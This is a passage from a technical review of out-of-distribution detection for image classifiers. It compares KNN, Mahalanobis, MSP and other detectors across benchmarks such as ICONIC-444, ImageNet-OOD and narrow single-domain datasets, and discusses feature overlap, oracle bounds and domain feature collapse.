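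KNN's near-OOD score falls by 10.5 points between the 200-class and 1,000-class tests, the largest fall of any detector. MSP loses 7.3 points and ASH 4.2. KNN plausibly does worse because, with five times as many classes, an unfamiliar object is more likely to have a close neighbour among the training features. However, the network also changes, from a ResNet-18 in the smaller test to a ResNet-50 in the larger one, so the falls can't be attributed to the number of classes alone.

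ASH's lead depends on the network. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) also tested a Swin Transformer, which processes an image in patches. On its features, KNN averaged 79.57% and ASH averaged 45.37%, which is worse than guessing. KNN may be the safer choice for someone who cannot test a detector on their own network first.

Pasarkar and Dieng propose a detector that measures how much a test vector would increase the diversity of each class's features. They object to KNN's search time, although in the 2022 measurements a search over 1% of ImageNet added no measurable delay. Like KNN, their detector uses the normalised penultimate features, together with the classifier's probabilities, so it also misses OOD inputs whose features match those of a training class.

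*Mining the Shadows* (Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the best OpenOOD detectors wrongly flag about 30% of in-distribution inputs.

### Food on a sorting machine

For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) built a new dataset for OOD detection instead of combining existing ones. They dropped food and other small objects through an industrial sorting machine and photographed them in mid-air against a blue background, producing more than 3.1 million images in 444 classes. A manual check of about 64,000 images found only 25 with unexpected objects.

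They trained classifiers for four tasks: 7 almond classes, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seeds and kernels, and 324 classes of undamaged food. For each task, near OOD means other food and far OOD means non-food objects such as glass and stones. Extreme OOD consists of ordinary photographs from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places365 and Textures. Synthetic OOD imitates faults such as noise and black frames.

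The table gives the percentage of OOD images accepted, averaged over the four tasks and two network designs. The first five columns use a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, and the last uses one that accepts 99%. GRAM checks correlations between activations in the network's intermediate layers.

| Detector | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic | Average | Average at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
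| GRAM | 35.74 | 19.75 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 13.98 | 23.47 |
| ViM | 45.37 | 32.42 | 15.92 | 14.07 | 26.94 | 44.69 |
| KNN | 43.75 | 33.64 | 18.93 | 20.26 | 29.14 | 49.37 |
| Mahalanobis | 48.23 | 36.92 | 20.35 | 23.74 | 32.31 | 48.67 |
| ASH | 62.47 | 49.56 | 55.66 | 56.93 | 56.15 | 76.73 |
| MSP | 68.81 | 60.65 | 57.20 | 62.36 | 62.26 | 81.45 |

KNN has the third-best average FPR95 of 22 detectors. Krumpl and colleagues argue that 5% is too much good food for a sorting plant to throw away, so they also report results at a stricter threshold that rejects less of it. At that threshold, KNN ranks sixth and accepts almost half of the OOD images.

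KNN accepts 18.93% of the extreme images, which are photographs such as landscapes that look nothing like an almond on a blue background. GRAM accepts essentially none of them. The networks must therefore compute something that distinguishes these photographs from food, but the distance between penultimate features does not reliably reflect it.

GRAM is not a general replacement. Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 58.7% for it on near-out-of-distribution images for CIFAR-10. Krumpl and colleagues used a modified implementation, which may explain part of the difference between the two groups' results.

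They suggest that feature-based detectors do well here because the food classes form compact, well-separated clusters. The ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them was about 3.67 for food and 1.31 for ImageNet. But they measured the food ratio on the 324-class task, where methods such as ASH begin to overtake KNN, so compact clusters cannot be the whole explanation. The number of classes may matter more, as the fall between ImageNet-200 and ImageNet also suggests.

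### Which detectors lead under which shift

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, first released in November 2025, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) compared detectors on a VGG-13 convolutional network that they trained from scratch and a large pretrained vision transformer that they fine-tuned. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its broad groups as labels, and Tiny ImageNet. They also varied the training method, including one that lets the network abstain for a penalty.

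A clustering algorithm sorted the OOD collections into near, middle and far groups, using distances measured in the features of CLIP, a separate model that links images to text. SVHN falls in the middle group for CIFAR-10 but in the far group for Tiny ImageNet.

Their main measures also differ. AURC averages the error rate among accepted inputs over all thresholds. AUGRC averages the share of all inputs that the detector accepts and the classifier gets wrong. An accepted OOD image counts as an error in both. They ranked the detectors in each setting and used statistical tests to find those indistinguishable from the best.

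| Inputs to catch | Leading detectors, VGG-13 | Leading detectors, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified ID images | MSP and other probability scores | MSP and other probability scores |
| Near OOD | Energy, MLS, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA |
| Middle and far OOD | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA |

The fDBD score uses the distance from a feature vector to the boundaries between classes, and CTM uses the vector's angle to the most similar class. GradNorm measures how much the last layer's weights would change if training pushed the prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes. Kernel PCA measures how badly a nonlinear summary of the training features reconstructs a new feature vector.

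The study does not include the KNN detector. The most similar method it tests is NNGuide, which multiplies an image's confidence score by its average similarity to the nearest training features, with each similarity weighted by that neighbour's confidence. Suppose two images both have a confidence of 10, and all their neighbours have a confidence of 8. If the cosine similarity to the neighbours is 0.9 for the first image and 0.4 for the second, their final scores are 10 × 7.2 = 72 and 10 × 3.2 = 32. NNGuide's success on the VGG-13 shows that neighbours add useful information to confidence, but not that neighbours alone would do as well.

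Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the learned features matter more than how sophisticated the score is. In the VGG-13 trained on Tiny ImageNet, the features of each class gather tightly around their mean, which suits scores based on angles and neighbours, while the transformer's classes are less compact. The two networks differ in both design and pretraining, so the study cannot establish which difference causes the change in ranking.

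### Sound and segmentation

The search needs only a vector for each input, so it can run on the penultimate features of sound recordings without modification.

For image segmentation, where the network labels every pixel, the detector can compute a nearest-neighbour distance for the feature vector at each location. The resulting map shows where an unfamiliar object is, which a single distance for the whole image would not. Storing vectors for every location takes far more space. With a 64 by 64 grid, 1,000 training images supply about 4.1 million vectors, more than three times as many as all of ImageNet does for classification.

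### What the choice of test images can hide

An average over several collections can hide severe feature overlap in one of them. Suppose a benchmark has two near and three far collections, and 40% of the images in each near collection have the same feature distribution as ID images. If the detector separates everything else perfectly, its AUROC is 80% on the near collections and 100% on the far ones, for an average of 92%. Adding five more far collections raises the average to 96% without any change to the detector.

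The same thing happens within a collection. On the almond task, GRAM accepted 93.4% of rye flakes and 90.6% of wood pellets, close to the 95% expected from random scores. These are two classes among hundreds, so they barely affect the average across classes.

Faulty test sets can also make ID and OOD data appear to overlap. Krumpl and colleagues point out that some OOD collections for ImageNet contain ID objects, such as aeroplanes in pictures of the sky. A detector that accepts such a picture as ID may be right, even though the benchmark counts this as an error.

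The easiest test for the method combines a broadly trained network with outliers that look very different from the training images. Broad training makes a network represent many properties, and such outliers are likely to differ from the training images in several of them. In the mushroom example, a network that had also learned to sort objects by colour could have detected the poisonous species.

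Krumpl and colleagues tested a small ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, on the almond task with and without ImageNet pretraining. Pretraining lowered KNN's FPR95 from 61.83% to 47.05% on near images, from 60.78% to 45.21% on far ones and from 34.07% to 19.53% on extreme ones. The extreme images include ImageNet's own test photographs, so the last gain comes partly from pretraining on similar images. This is less of a concern for the near and far images, which come from the sorting machine. On those, KNN still accepted nearly half of the foreign objects after pretraining.

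## Cats, dogs and ImageNet: measuring how much features overlap

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) until it labelled about 95% of images correctly. When they showed it dogs and plotted the features along their two directions of greatest variation, the dogs' features almost entirely covered the cats'. The Mahalanobis score was barely better than guessing at separating dogs from the training classes, with an AUROC of 53.7%.

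As with the network trained only on trucks and cars, the training loss explains why. Fur, eyes and legs are enough to tell a cat from an aeroplane or a truck, and dogs have them too. Because no dog appears in training, giving cats and dogs identical features doesn't increase the loss. If dogs were a fourth class, a network that gave them the same features as cats could do no better than assign "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5 each. Its loss would be 0.69 on every cat or dog image, compared with 0.05 for a network that gives the right answer a probability of 0.95.

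The loss doesn't force the features of cats and dogs to overlap, though. A network might learn to detect pointed ears, since they also distinguish cats from trucks, and a floppy-eared dog would then have different features from the cats. But the loss doesn't favour ear shape over fur, and it doesn't reward learning anything that every training image shares, such as being a photograph.

This experiment is stronger evidence of a detection failure than of complete overlap. The plot covers only two of the network's 512 feature dimensions, and the Mahalanobis distance might suit these features badly. A classifier trained to tell the dogs' features from the others would show whether the overlap is complete, but Li and colleagues report none for this network.

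*ImageNet-OOD* raises a different objection, using the example of a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. One could equally call it a classifier of animals and vehicles, which would make a cat an unusual example of a known class. By the same reasoning, the three-class network could be right to accept a dog. But that doesn't help a user who sees a dog labelled "cat", and Li and colleagues argue that the user ultimately decides what counts as OOD.

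The same overlap affects class scores. When Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks, its confidence on dogs had almost the same distribution as its confidence on trucks. Confidence also drops on the many ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes, even though these images are ID. Confidence-based scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. MSP accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average across 14 ImageNet networks and three OOD collections.

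### Splitting the error with an oracle

Li and colleagues measured overlap on a larger scale with four networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16. Their OOD images came from Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD. ImageNet-OOD contains 31,807 photographs from 637 classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000. Its makers drew them from the larger collection that ImageNet comes from, so a detector can make little use of differences in style.

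For each network and OOD collection, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images and tested it on held-out images. They call it the oracle because a real detector has no examples of the OOD inputs it must detect. Its AUROC is their estimate of the best that any detector could do with those features.

They also calculated how well the Mahalanobis distance would do if it used only the most helpful directions, where a direction is a weighted combination of features. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the pooled ID and OOD features varied most. They then kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, choosing the number that gave the highest AUROC.

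Suppose the ordinary Mahalanobis distance scores 75%, the version with selected directions 87% and the oracle 93%. The total error of 25 points then has three parts:

- Indistinguishable features account for 7 points, the error that remains even for the oracle.
- Irrelevant directions account for 12 points, the gain from selecting directions.
- Other causes account for the remaining 6 points.

In the real experiment, the oracle could not cleanly separate ID from OOD images on the harder collections. Selecting directions improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance for all four networks, by more than 10 points on average. For the two transformers, it then performed almost as well as the oracle.

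The division between irrelevant directions and other causes is somewhat arbitrary. Principal component analysis finds directions with a lot of variation, which need not be the ones that separate ID from OOD. The oracle's score is a position along the single direction that best separates the two groups, so one could attribute the entire gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle to not knowing that direction.

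### What irrelevant directions cost

Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which even a perfect density estimate is not the best score. ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD values follow the same distribution shifted to a mean of 2. Ranking values by their true ID density means ranking them by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Ranking by the value itself would give 92.1%, but choosing that ranking requires knowing that OOD values tend to be higher.

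The loss grows with the number of features, just as differences in shape hid the mushrooms' colour in the search over raw numbers. With 100 independent features, only the first shifted by 2, ranking by distance from the ID mean gives an AUROC of about 58%. Keeping only ten features, including the shifted one, raises it to about 70%. Ranking by the shifted feature alone, in the direction of the shift, gives 92.1%.

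The Mahalanobis distance can make detection worse by magnifying directions in which the training features vary little. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix of ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. This described the ID features less accurately, but detection of ImageNet-OOD images improved at every step.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, explains a similar effect with a short formula. Let Δ be the difference between the ID and OOD means, λᵢ the variance along the i-th principal direction, and sᵢ the share of the squared length of Δ along that direction. If both groups have the same covariance, their squared separation is

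$$\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta=\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\sum_i\frac{s_i}{\lambda_i}$$

Dividing by λᵢ gives the most weight to the directions with the smallest variances, which are the hardest to estimate. If the useful difference lies in other directions, this mostly amplifies noise. In four of Balachandran's tests on text and documents, the 10% of directions with the most variance contained between 86% and 94% of the difference. Moving the covariance matrix closer to the identity usually raised AUROC, by up to 8 points. These tests used measurements of how a network's features respond to disturbances, so they support this explanation but don't directly confirm it for ImageNet features.

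Normalising the features removes some of this error without OOD data. With that change, the Mahalanobis distance beat the KNN detector in every case Müller and Hein considered. The gain of more than 10 points from selecting directions therefore measures the original Mahalanobis score, not the least error a detector must make without OOD data.

### Useful directions differ between OOD collections

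Directions that help detect one kind of unfamiliar image can make detection of other kinds worse, so a designer cannot rely on finding one set and reusing it for every kind. When Li and colleagues tested this with ViT-S/16, the 32 directions computed from ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist considerably worse.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, ran a larger test on 11 ImageNet networks and six kinds of network trained on CIFAR-100. They fitted a linear classifier to half of an OOD collection and tested it on the other half, much like the oracle. They then refitted it on all the other collections and tested it on the same images. For comparison, they used a fixed score that needs no OOD data and combines the distance to the nearest class with the variance of the distances to all classes. The table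 gives average AUROC in per cent.

| Training set | No OOD data | Fitted to the same collection | Fitted to other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 89.13 | 98.91 | 91.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.84 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

Examples from the wrong collections were worse than no examples on CIFAR-100, but they still added 2.5 points on ImageNet. The useful directions on ImageNet are therefore partly shared, and a single set of directions is more promising than the ViT-S/16 result suggests. Lee and Kang pooled four collections for this fit, while Li and colleagues took their directions from one. The loss from changing collections also shrank as Lee and Kang added more collections, and it was still shrinking when they had none left to add.

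Their formula for this loss uses an angle. Let Δ be the shift from the ID mean to the mean of the tested collection, with its length measured relative to the spread of the features, and let θ be the angle between it and the average shift of the other collections. A classifier fitted to the same collection separates the means by ‖Δ‖ standard deviations, and one fitted to the others separates them by only ‖Δ‖ cos θ. The loss is therefore

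$$\lVert\Delta\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

For complete ImageNet feature vectors, the average length was 3.55 and the average cosine was 0.49. If the scores are normally distributed, these values give AUROCs of about 99% and 89%, close to the 98.91% and 91.65% in the table.

Lee and Kang trace much of the problem to class identity. A collection of plant photographs might lie near the flower classes, so a classifier fitted to it could learn to flag anything near those classes. To test this, they gave a linear classifier the distances from each image to all the class means, either in class order or sorted by size, which hides which class each distance belongs to. On ImageNet, changing collections lowered performance by 8.33 points when the distances were in class order and by 3.11 points when they were sorted.

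A linear classifier can separate two image collections by their source as well as by what the pictures show. In one of Balachandran's tests, such a classifier separated CIFAR-10 from STL-10 almost perfectly, although the two datasets share nine of their ten classes. An oracle fitted to iNaturalist or Textures may therefore score highly because the images come from a different source, and so understate how much the features of new objects overlap with those of familiar ones. ImageNet-OOD is less prone to this problem because its images come from the same source as the training data.

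### Larger networks

Li and colleagues repeated the oracle test on 12 networks of increasing size to measure how much larger networks and broader training reduce the overlap. The largest, a ViT-G/14, was trained with DINOv2 on 142 million unlabelled images. On ImageNet-OOD, indistinguishable features still accounted for more than 5 points of error. By the bound derived from Theorem 6.1's setting, an error of exactly 5 points would mean that at most 10% of the OOD images have the same feature distribution as ID images.

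The oracle improved only slowly as networks grew, and the best of six ordinary detectors stayed below it at every size. Selecting directions for the Mahalanobis distance closed much of this gap. Even with large networks, detectors therefore still lose a good deal of accuracy because they lack information about which directions to use.

Li and colleagues also plotted MSP's AUROC against classification accuracy for 54 networks. AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy up to about 75%. Above that, the training data mattered more, and networks that had already trained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection did much better on ImageNet-OOD than others of similar accuracy. The ImageNet-OOD photographs come from that collection, so they are a weak test of how these networks handle unfamiliar objects.

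Detection can also get worse as accuracy rises when network size stays fixed. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways. Using 21 detectors and eight OOD datasets, they found that detection first improved with accuracy and then declined.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) offer a harder test for recent networks in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They started with 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators compared each image with similar classes and searched the web for its source. They kept 655 images that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. All of these images had passed ImageNet's selection, so a detector cannot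 use their source to distinguish them from other ImageNet images.

The table shows the lowest FPR95 that any of 21 detectors achieved on each network. KNN was one of the 21, so its FPR95 was at least as high as the value shown. Accuracy is measured against the corrected ImageNet labels.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy (%) | Lowest FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 84.9 | 80.2 |
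| ConvNeXtV2-L | 198 million | 90.3 | 67.8 |
| EVA02-L | 305 million | 91.5 | 65.0 |
| DINOv2-g | 1.1 billion | 89.1 | 68.7 |
| DINOv3-7B | 6.7 billion | 90.1 | 64.4 |

DINOv3-7B has about 22 times as many parameters as EVA02-L but accepts nearly the same share of the OOD images. On ImageNet-OOD, the best detector for EVA02-L reached an AUROC of 96.2%, higher than the DINOv2 oracle's. EVA02-L had trained on the labelled images of ImageNet-21K, so this result is weak evidence of how well the detector works on objects the model has never seen.

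High FPR95 values do not show that the features overlap. Another test by Rozumnyi and colleagues suggests that most of this error has a different cause. They used networks that place images and text in the same feature space, so a picture can be compared with the name of any object. With only the 1,000 ImageNet class names, the best detector on one such network, SigLIP2-g, accepted 71.8% of the OOD images. Adding thousands of names of other plausible objects lowered this to about 51%. Adding the correct names of the OOD objects lowered it to 6.0%.

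The image features were the same each time. By the bound on FPR95, at most about 6% of these images can have features distributed like those of ID images. The network had represented nearly all the relevant differences, but the detector lacked the names needed to find them. Although no real detector would have every correct name, the test shows more clearly than the FPR95 values in the table whether information is missing from the features or present but unused.

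### Does the argument apply to nearest neighbours?

Li and colleagues cite the KNN detector but report no results for it, even in their appendices. The distance-based methods they test are the Mahalanobis score and its variants. They call the oracle's remaining error irreducible for every feature-based method, but their oracle is linear, so this does not strictly follow for k-NN search.

Suppose there is one feature, ID inputs have values of −1 or 1 in equal numbers, and all OOD inputs have the value 0. A linear score can only rank inputs from low to high or from high to low, and both orders put half the ID inputs above the OOD inputs and half below, so the AUROC is 50%. A k-NN search with enough training data gives every ID input a distance of 0 and every OOD input a distance of 1, so its AUROC is 100%. The linear oracle would have the maximum error even though the ID and OOD features do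 not overlap.

Lee and Kang's results suggest that such arrangements are not common enough to matter much. When they replaced their linear classifier with a network with two hidden layers, which can learn curved boundaries, AUROC on the same OOD collection rose from 98.91% to 99.08% on ImageNet and fell slightly on CIFAR-100. With hundreds or thousands of features, a flat boundary is usually flexible enough. They did not include ImageNet-OOD, so the oracle's 5 points of error there might still be a little too high.

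*ImageNet-OOD* supplies the missing KNN results. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

| Detector | ImageNet-OOD | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|
| KNN | 59.3 | 76.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| MSP | 79.8 | 84.6 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 87.6 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 88.9 |

KNN performs worst of these methods on ImageNet-OOD, so leaving it out did not make the argument look stronger than it is. It does worse than the Mahalanobis score even though it uses ordinary Euclidean distance, which does not magnify low-variance directions. Weighting all directions equally is evidently not enough when only a few are useful.

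The distance also responds strongly to differences unrelated to new classes. In another test, *ImageNet-OOD* counted sketches of known objects as ID and photographs of unknown objects as OOD. KNN's AUROC was 26.3%, which means that in about three quarters of sketch-photograph pairs, it gave the sketch a larger distance than the unknown object. MSP reached 46.4%, only slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

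Balachandran compared KNN and Mahalanobis with a linear oracle, a classifier that had seen OOD examples, on the same penultimate features. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as OOD, the oracle's AUROC was 95.3%, while the better of KNN and Mahalanobis reached 63.5%. The oracle therefore fell less than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC, compared with 36.5 points for the better detector. In this case, at least, indistinguishable features were not KNN's main problem.

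Balachandran argues that a detector fitted only to ID data has no information about the OOD mean, so it cannot identify the direction towards it. He proves that AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance depends on the size of the shift relative to the ID spread, not on its direction. He extends this result to k-NN, which is not quite right, because the effect of a shift on Euclidean distance also depends on whether the ID data are widely or narrowly spread in that direction. But k-NN, like the Mahalanobis distance, has no information about the OOD mean.

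### Recommendations and replies

Li and colleagues recommend first deciding whether a system should detect a change or cope with it. A hospital may want its classifier to work on images from another hospital's scanner rather than reject them. The two aims can conflict. In one experiment, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to give all ten classes equal probability on a set of extra images from outside those classes. This improved detection of most new classes, though not MNIST digits, and reduced accuracy on altered images of the known classes by more than 10%.

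They consider adding an "anything else" class the most natural correction for detecting new classes, provided its examples resemble the inputs to be caught. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network caught bottles and cans but missed hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. They accept that representative examples are often unavailable, as in autonomous driving, where each unfamiliar object may be different.

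They also recommend pretraining on many classes, but insist that scale alone will not solve the problem. They advise caution with methods that measure uncertainty about a network's weights, because as ID data accumulate, this uncertainty shrinks and detection gets worse. Learning without labels does not solve the problem in general either. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that detection must fail when what the network learns is independent of the labels that define ID.

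Finally, they recommend developing methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but they do not propose one. By Bayes' rule, such a method needs some description of OOD inputs, which has to come from examples or from an assumption like the one in Theorem 6.1.

The title and abstract of the conference version, *Position* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), refer to supervised classifiers, and the extended version's abstract adds generative models. The criticism that classifiers answer "the wrong question" is fair in the cat and dog example, where the network had no reason to learn the difference. It is less fair for large networks, whose features often contain the information needed to tell whether an input is out of distribution.

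Balachandran's paper is the most direct published reply. He accepts the diagnosis and sees the gap between his own oracle and ordinary detectors as another example of it. But he also shows that a faulty benchmark can produce the same gap. In one document benchmark, the network had trained on the supposed OOD class, and documents from that class were still in the detector's reference set. The oracle scored 100% and KNN 63.4%. After he removed the class and retrained the network, KNN reached 92.4% on the same documents.

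## Classifiers trained on one kind of image

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet mix animals, vehicles and much else, but many classifiers in use are trained on only one kind of picture, such as microscope slides or satellite views. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, call such training sets single-domain. They found that detectors built on these classifiers can fail on images that look nothing like the training data. For one classifier, which recognises tissue types in colon slides, the KNN detector flags 95% of MNIST's handwritten digits only if it also rejects 26.7% of the genuine slides.

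The study used 11 datasets: butterflies, playing cards, colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite views, clothing, food, waste, plant leaves, rocks and yoga poses. For each one, it set aside a random third of the classes, trained on the rest, and repeated this with five random choices of classes. The classes set aside served as adjacent OOD data, meaning new classes of the same kind of image. For example, a satellite classifier trained on houses and factories might be tested on forests and rivers. The unrelated OOD images came from MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a collection of chest X-rays and Tiny ImageNet. The main classifier was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the narrow dataset.

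### How to read the error rates

Yang and colleagues scored their detectors with the OpenOOD software, so they follow Zhang and colleagues' convention. FPR95 here is a false-alarm rate, the share of ID images that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD images. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) object to choosing a new threshold for each OOD collection, because a system in use has only one threshold.

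The table gives false-alarm rates for the colon classifier in per cent, and each row has its own threshold.

| Images to catch | KNN | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 12.4 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.9 | 46.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.6 | 66.9 |
| MNIST | 26.7 | 38.2 |
| Places365 | 4.3 | 36.9 |
| SVHN | 16.0 | 63.5 |
| Textures | 17.8 | 96.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5.0 | 72.4 |
| Average | 13.2 | 53.0 |
| Held-out colon classes | 40.0 | 59.1 |

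A single threshold that caught 95% of the images in every unrelated collection would have to be strict enough for the MNIST digits, so it would reject at least 26.7% of genuine slides on average. The paper's abstract reports 53% for MNIST, but in its tables 53.0% is the softmax score's average over all eight collections.

KNN does better than MSP on everything except the X-rays, and 13.2% is hardly the "catastrophic" failure that the paper describes. But that figure is an average, and results vary widely between the five choices of classes. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues report almost the same average for colon slides, 13.26%, with a spread of 17.17 points, so whether the detector flags a digit as foreign depends heavily on which tissue types the classifier learned.

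Detection is worse for other datasets. The average false-alarm rate on unrelated images is 31.3% for the satellite classifier (AUROC 92.9%) and 62.7% for the food classifier (AUROC 74.2%). The food classifier's false-alarm rate is nearly as high for street scenes and house numbers as for unfamiliar dishes, where it is 73.3%.

### Why training can discard what every image shares

Yang and colleagues explain these failures with a theorem about compression. It divides an image x into class features x_y, which determine the label y, and domain features x_d, which identify the kind of image. It also uses mutual information, written I(a; b), which measures how many bits of uncertainty about b disappear once a is known. Mutual information is zero when a and b are independent. The theorem concerns a representation z of the image that minimises

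$$\mathcal L = I(x;z)-\beta\, I(z;y)$$

The first term charges for everything that z records about the image. The second rewards what z records about the label, and β sets the exchange rate between them. Suppose that x_d and x_y are independent, that the class features alone determine the training labels, and that z keeps all the information in x that helps to predict them. Then every z that minimises the loss satisfies

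$$I(x_d;z)=0$$

In the proof, all representations that keep everything about the label have the same second term, so the smallest one has the lowest loss. With six equally common tissue types, recording the type takes log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. If half the slides have a dark stain and half a light one, regardless of tissue type, recording the stain as well takes 3.58 bits and predicts the label no better, so the representation with the lowest loss leaves the stain out. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined model that classifies Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur and ignores his colour.

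Independence and complete compression are both strong conditions. If one tissue type tended to take a darker stain, the stain would help predict tissue type, and the network could learn to represent it. Cross-entropy also has no explicit penalty for retaining extra information. Yang and colleagues treat supervised training as a variation of the loss above, and they accept that real training may not compress fully.

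The theorem restricts what features record about differences among training images, but it also leaves open how they respond to values that never occurred in training, which matters for detection. Mutual information depends on how the data vary. If every training slide has a white background, the background has zero mutual information with every possible feature, including one that would change sharply if the background were black. Some other pressure, such as the weight decay that would remove colour in the mushroom example, has to make the network insensitive to a black background.

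For partial compression, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which links missing information to unavoidable errors. Suppose a detector must decide which of two equally common kinds of image it has received, a question worth one bit. If the features contain I bits about the answer, the error rate e satisfies

$$-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)\ \ge\ 1-I$$

With I = 0.1, the error rate is at least 32%. So little information guarantees frequent errors, so an accurate detector proves that the information is there. But a detector can also make frequent errors because it fails to use the information, so errors alone do not prove that the information is missing. Yang and colleagues admit this, and say that their experiments do not directly measure the information lost. In their kidney-tissue results, for example, KNN has a false-alarm rate of 31.6% on unrelated images, while the Mahalanobis distance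 achieves 3.8% on the same features.

### Signs of collapse in the features

*Beyond the Class Subspace* examines the features themselves, in eight of the datasets. Yang and colleagues measure how many directions the features really use by a quantity called effective rank. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along the i-th principal direction, then

$$r_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

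Variance spread equally over six directions gives an effective rank of 6. If one direction has 90% of the variance and another has the remaining 10%, the effective rank is about 1.4.

The colon classifier, trained on six classes, produces feature vectors with 2,048 entries but an effective rank of 5.2. Differences between slides of the same class make up only 0.9% of the variance. In six of the eight datasets, the effective rank is between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. The exceptions are waste, with an effective rank of 79 for six classes, and rocks, with 308 for five. Images within those classes vary much more, and these two datasets serve as examples of mild collapse.

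These measurements are good evidence of compression but poor predictors of detection performance. Relative to its number of classes, the colon classifier is the most compressed of the eight, and it has the lowest KNN false-alarm rate on unrelated images. The rock classifier is the least compressed, and its rate of 60.4% is the second highest. Compression is evidently only one reason detectors fail on narrow datasets.

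The compression still leaves some trace of an unfamiliar kind of image. Yang and colleagues split each feature vector into a part along the main class directions and a remainder. In 38 of 40 training runs, the remainder was longer on average for OOD images than for ID images. Such a difference has little effect on a plain Euclidean search if it is small compared with the distances between classes.

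The clearest evidence that narrow training weakens k-NN detection comes from the 2025 experiments with DINOv2. A k-NN search on the features of a small DINOv2 network had an average false-alarm rate of 0.9% on unrelated images. After Yang and colleagues trained the network further on the narrow datasets, the rate rose to 25.4%. Learning the narrow classes removed or obscured information that had separated these images almost perfectly.

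### Searching in two feature spaces

Their remedy is to keep an unmodified copy of DINOv2 alongside the classifier, much as DN2 relied on an unmodified ImageNet network. The detector then works in two stages.

1. Compute the new image's DINOv2 features and measure the distance to the 50th-nearest training image.
2. Reject the image if this distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the same distance for the training images.
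3. If the image passes, compute the classifier's own features and run the ordinary k-NN search on them.
4. Reject the image if the second distance exceeds its own threshold, and otherwise keep the classifier's label.

The first stage's threshold for colon slides is about 0.47, so it would reject a handwritten digit at a distance of 1.4. It would accept a slide of an unfamiliar tissue at a distance of 0.3, because DINOv2 embeds that slide close to other colon slides, and the second search would have to detect it.

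The table gives average false-alarm rates over ten datasets, in per cent. It leaves out rocks, where the method fails.

| Detector | Held-out classes | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| KNN on the classifier's features | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| KNN on DINOv2 features | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| Both stages | 64.3 | 2.5 |

A nearest-neighbour search over DINOv2 features almost always distinguishes satellite images from digits, but it separates unfamiliar land uses from familiar ones poorly. A search over the classifier's features is better at detecting new land uses and far worse at detecting unrelated images. Combining the two searches keeps nearly all of both advantages.

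Pretrained features do carry some information about classes, however. Their average AUROC on held-out classes is 65.1%, against 76.1% for the classifier's features, and on clothing they do better than the classifier, at 78.4% against 75.1%. Results also depend on the choice of score. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang et al.) applies the Mahalanobis distance to DINOv2 features of colon slides and reports an AUROC of 28.6% on held-out tissue types, which means that unfamiliar tissue usually scores as more typical than familiar tissue. The paper concludes that the features retain no information about tissue type, but features without that information would give about 50%. KNN reaches 73.0% on DINOv2 features of the same dataset, so at least some of the information is there.

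The results by dataset, again as false-alarm rates in per cent, show how consistent the gain is on unrelated images.

| Training images | Held-out, KNN | Held-out, both stages | Unrelated, KNN | Unrelated, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 40.0 | 41.5 | 13.2 | 0.2 |
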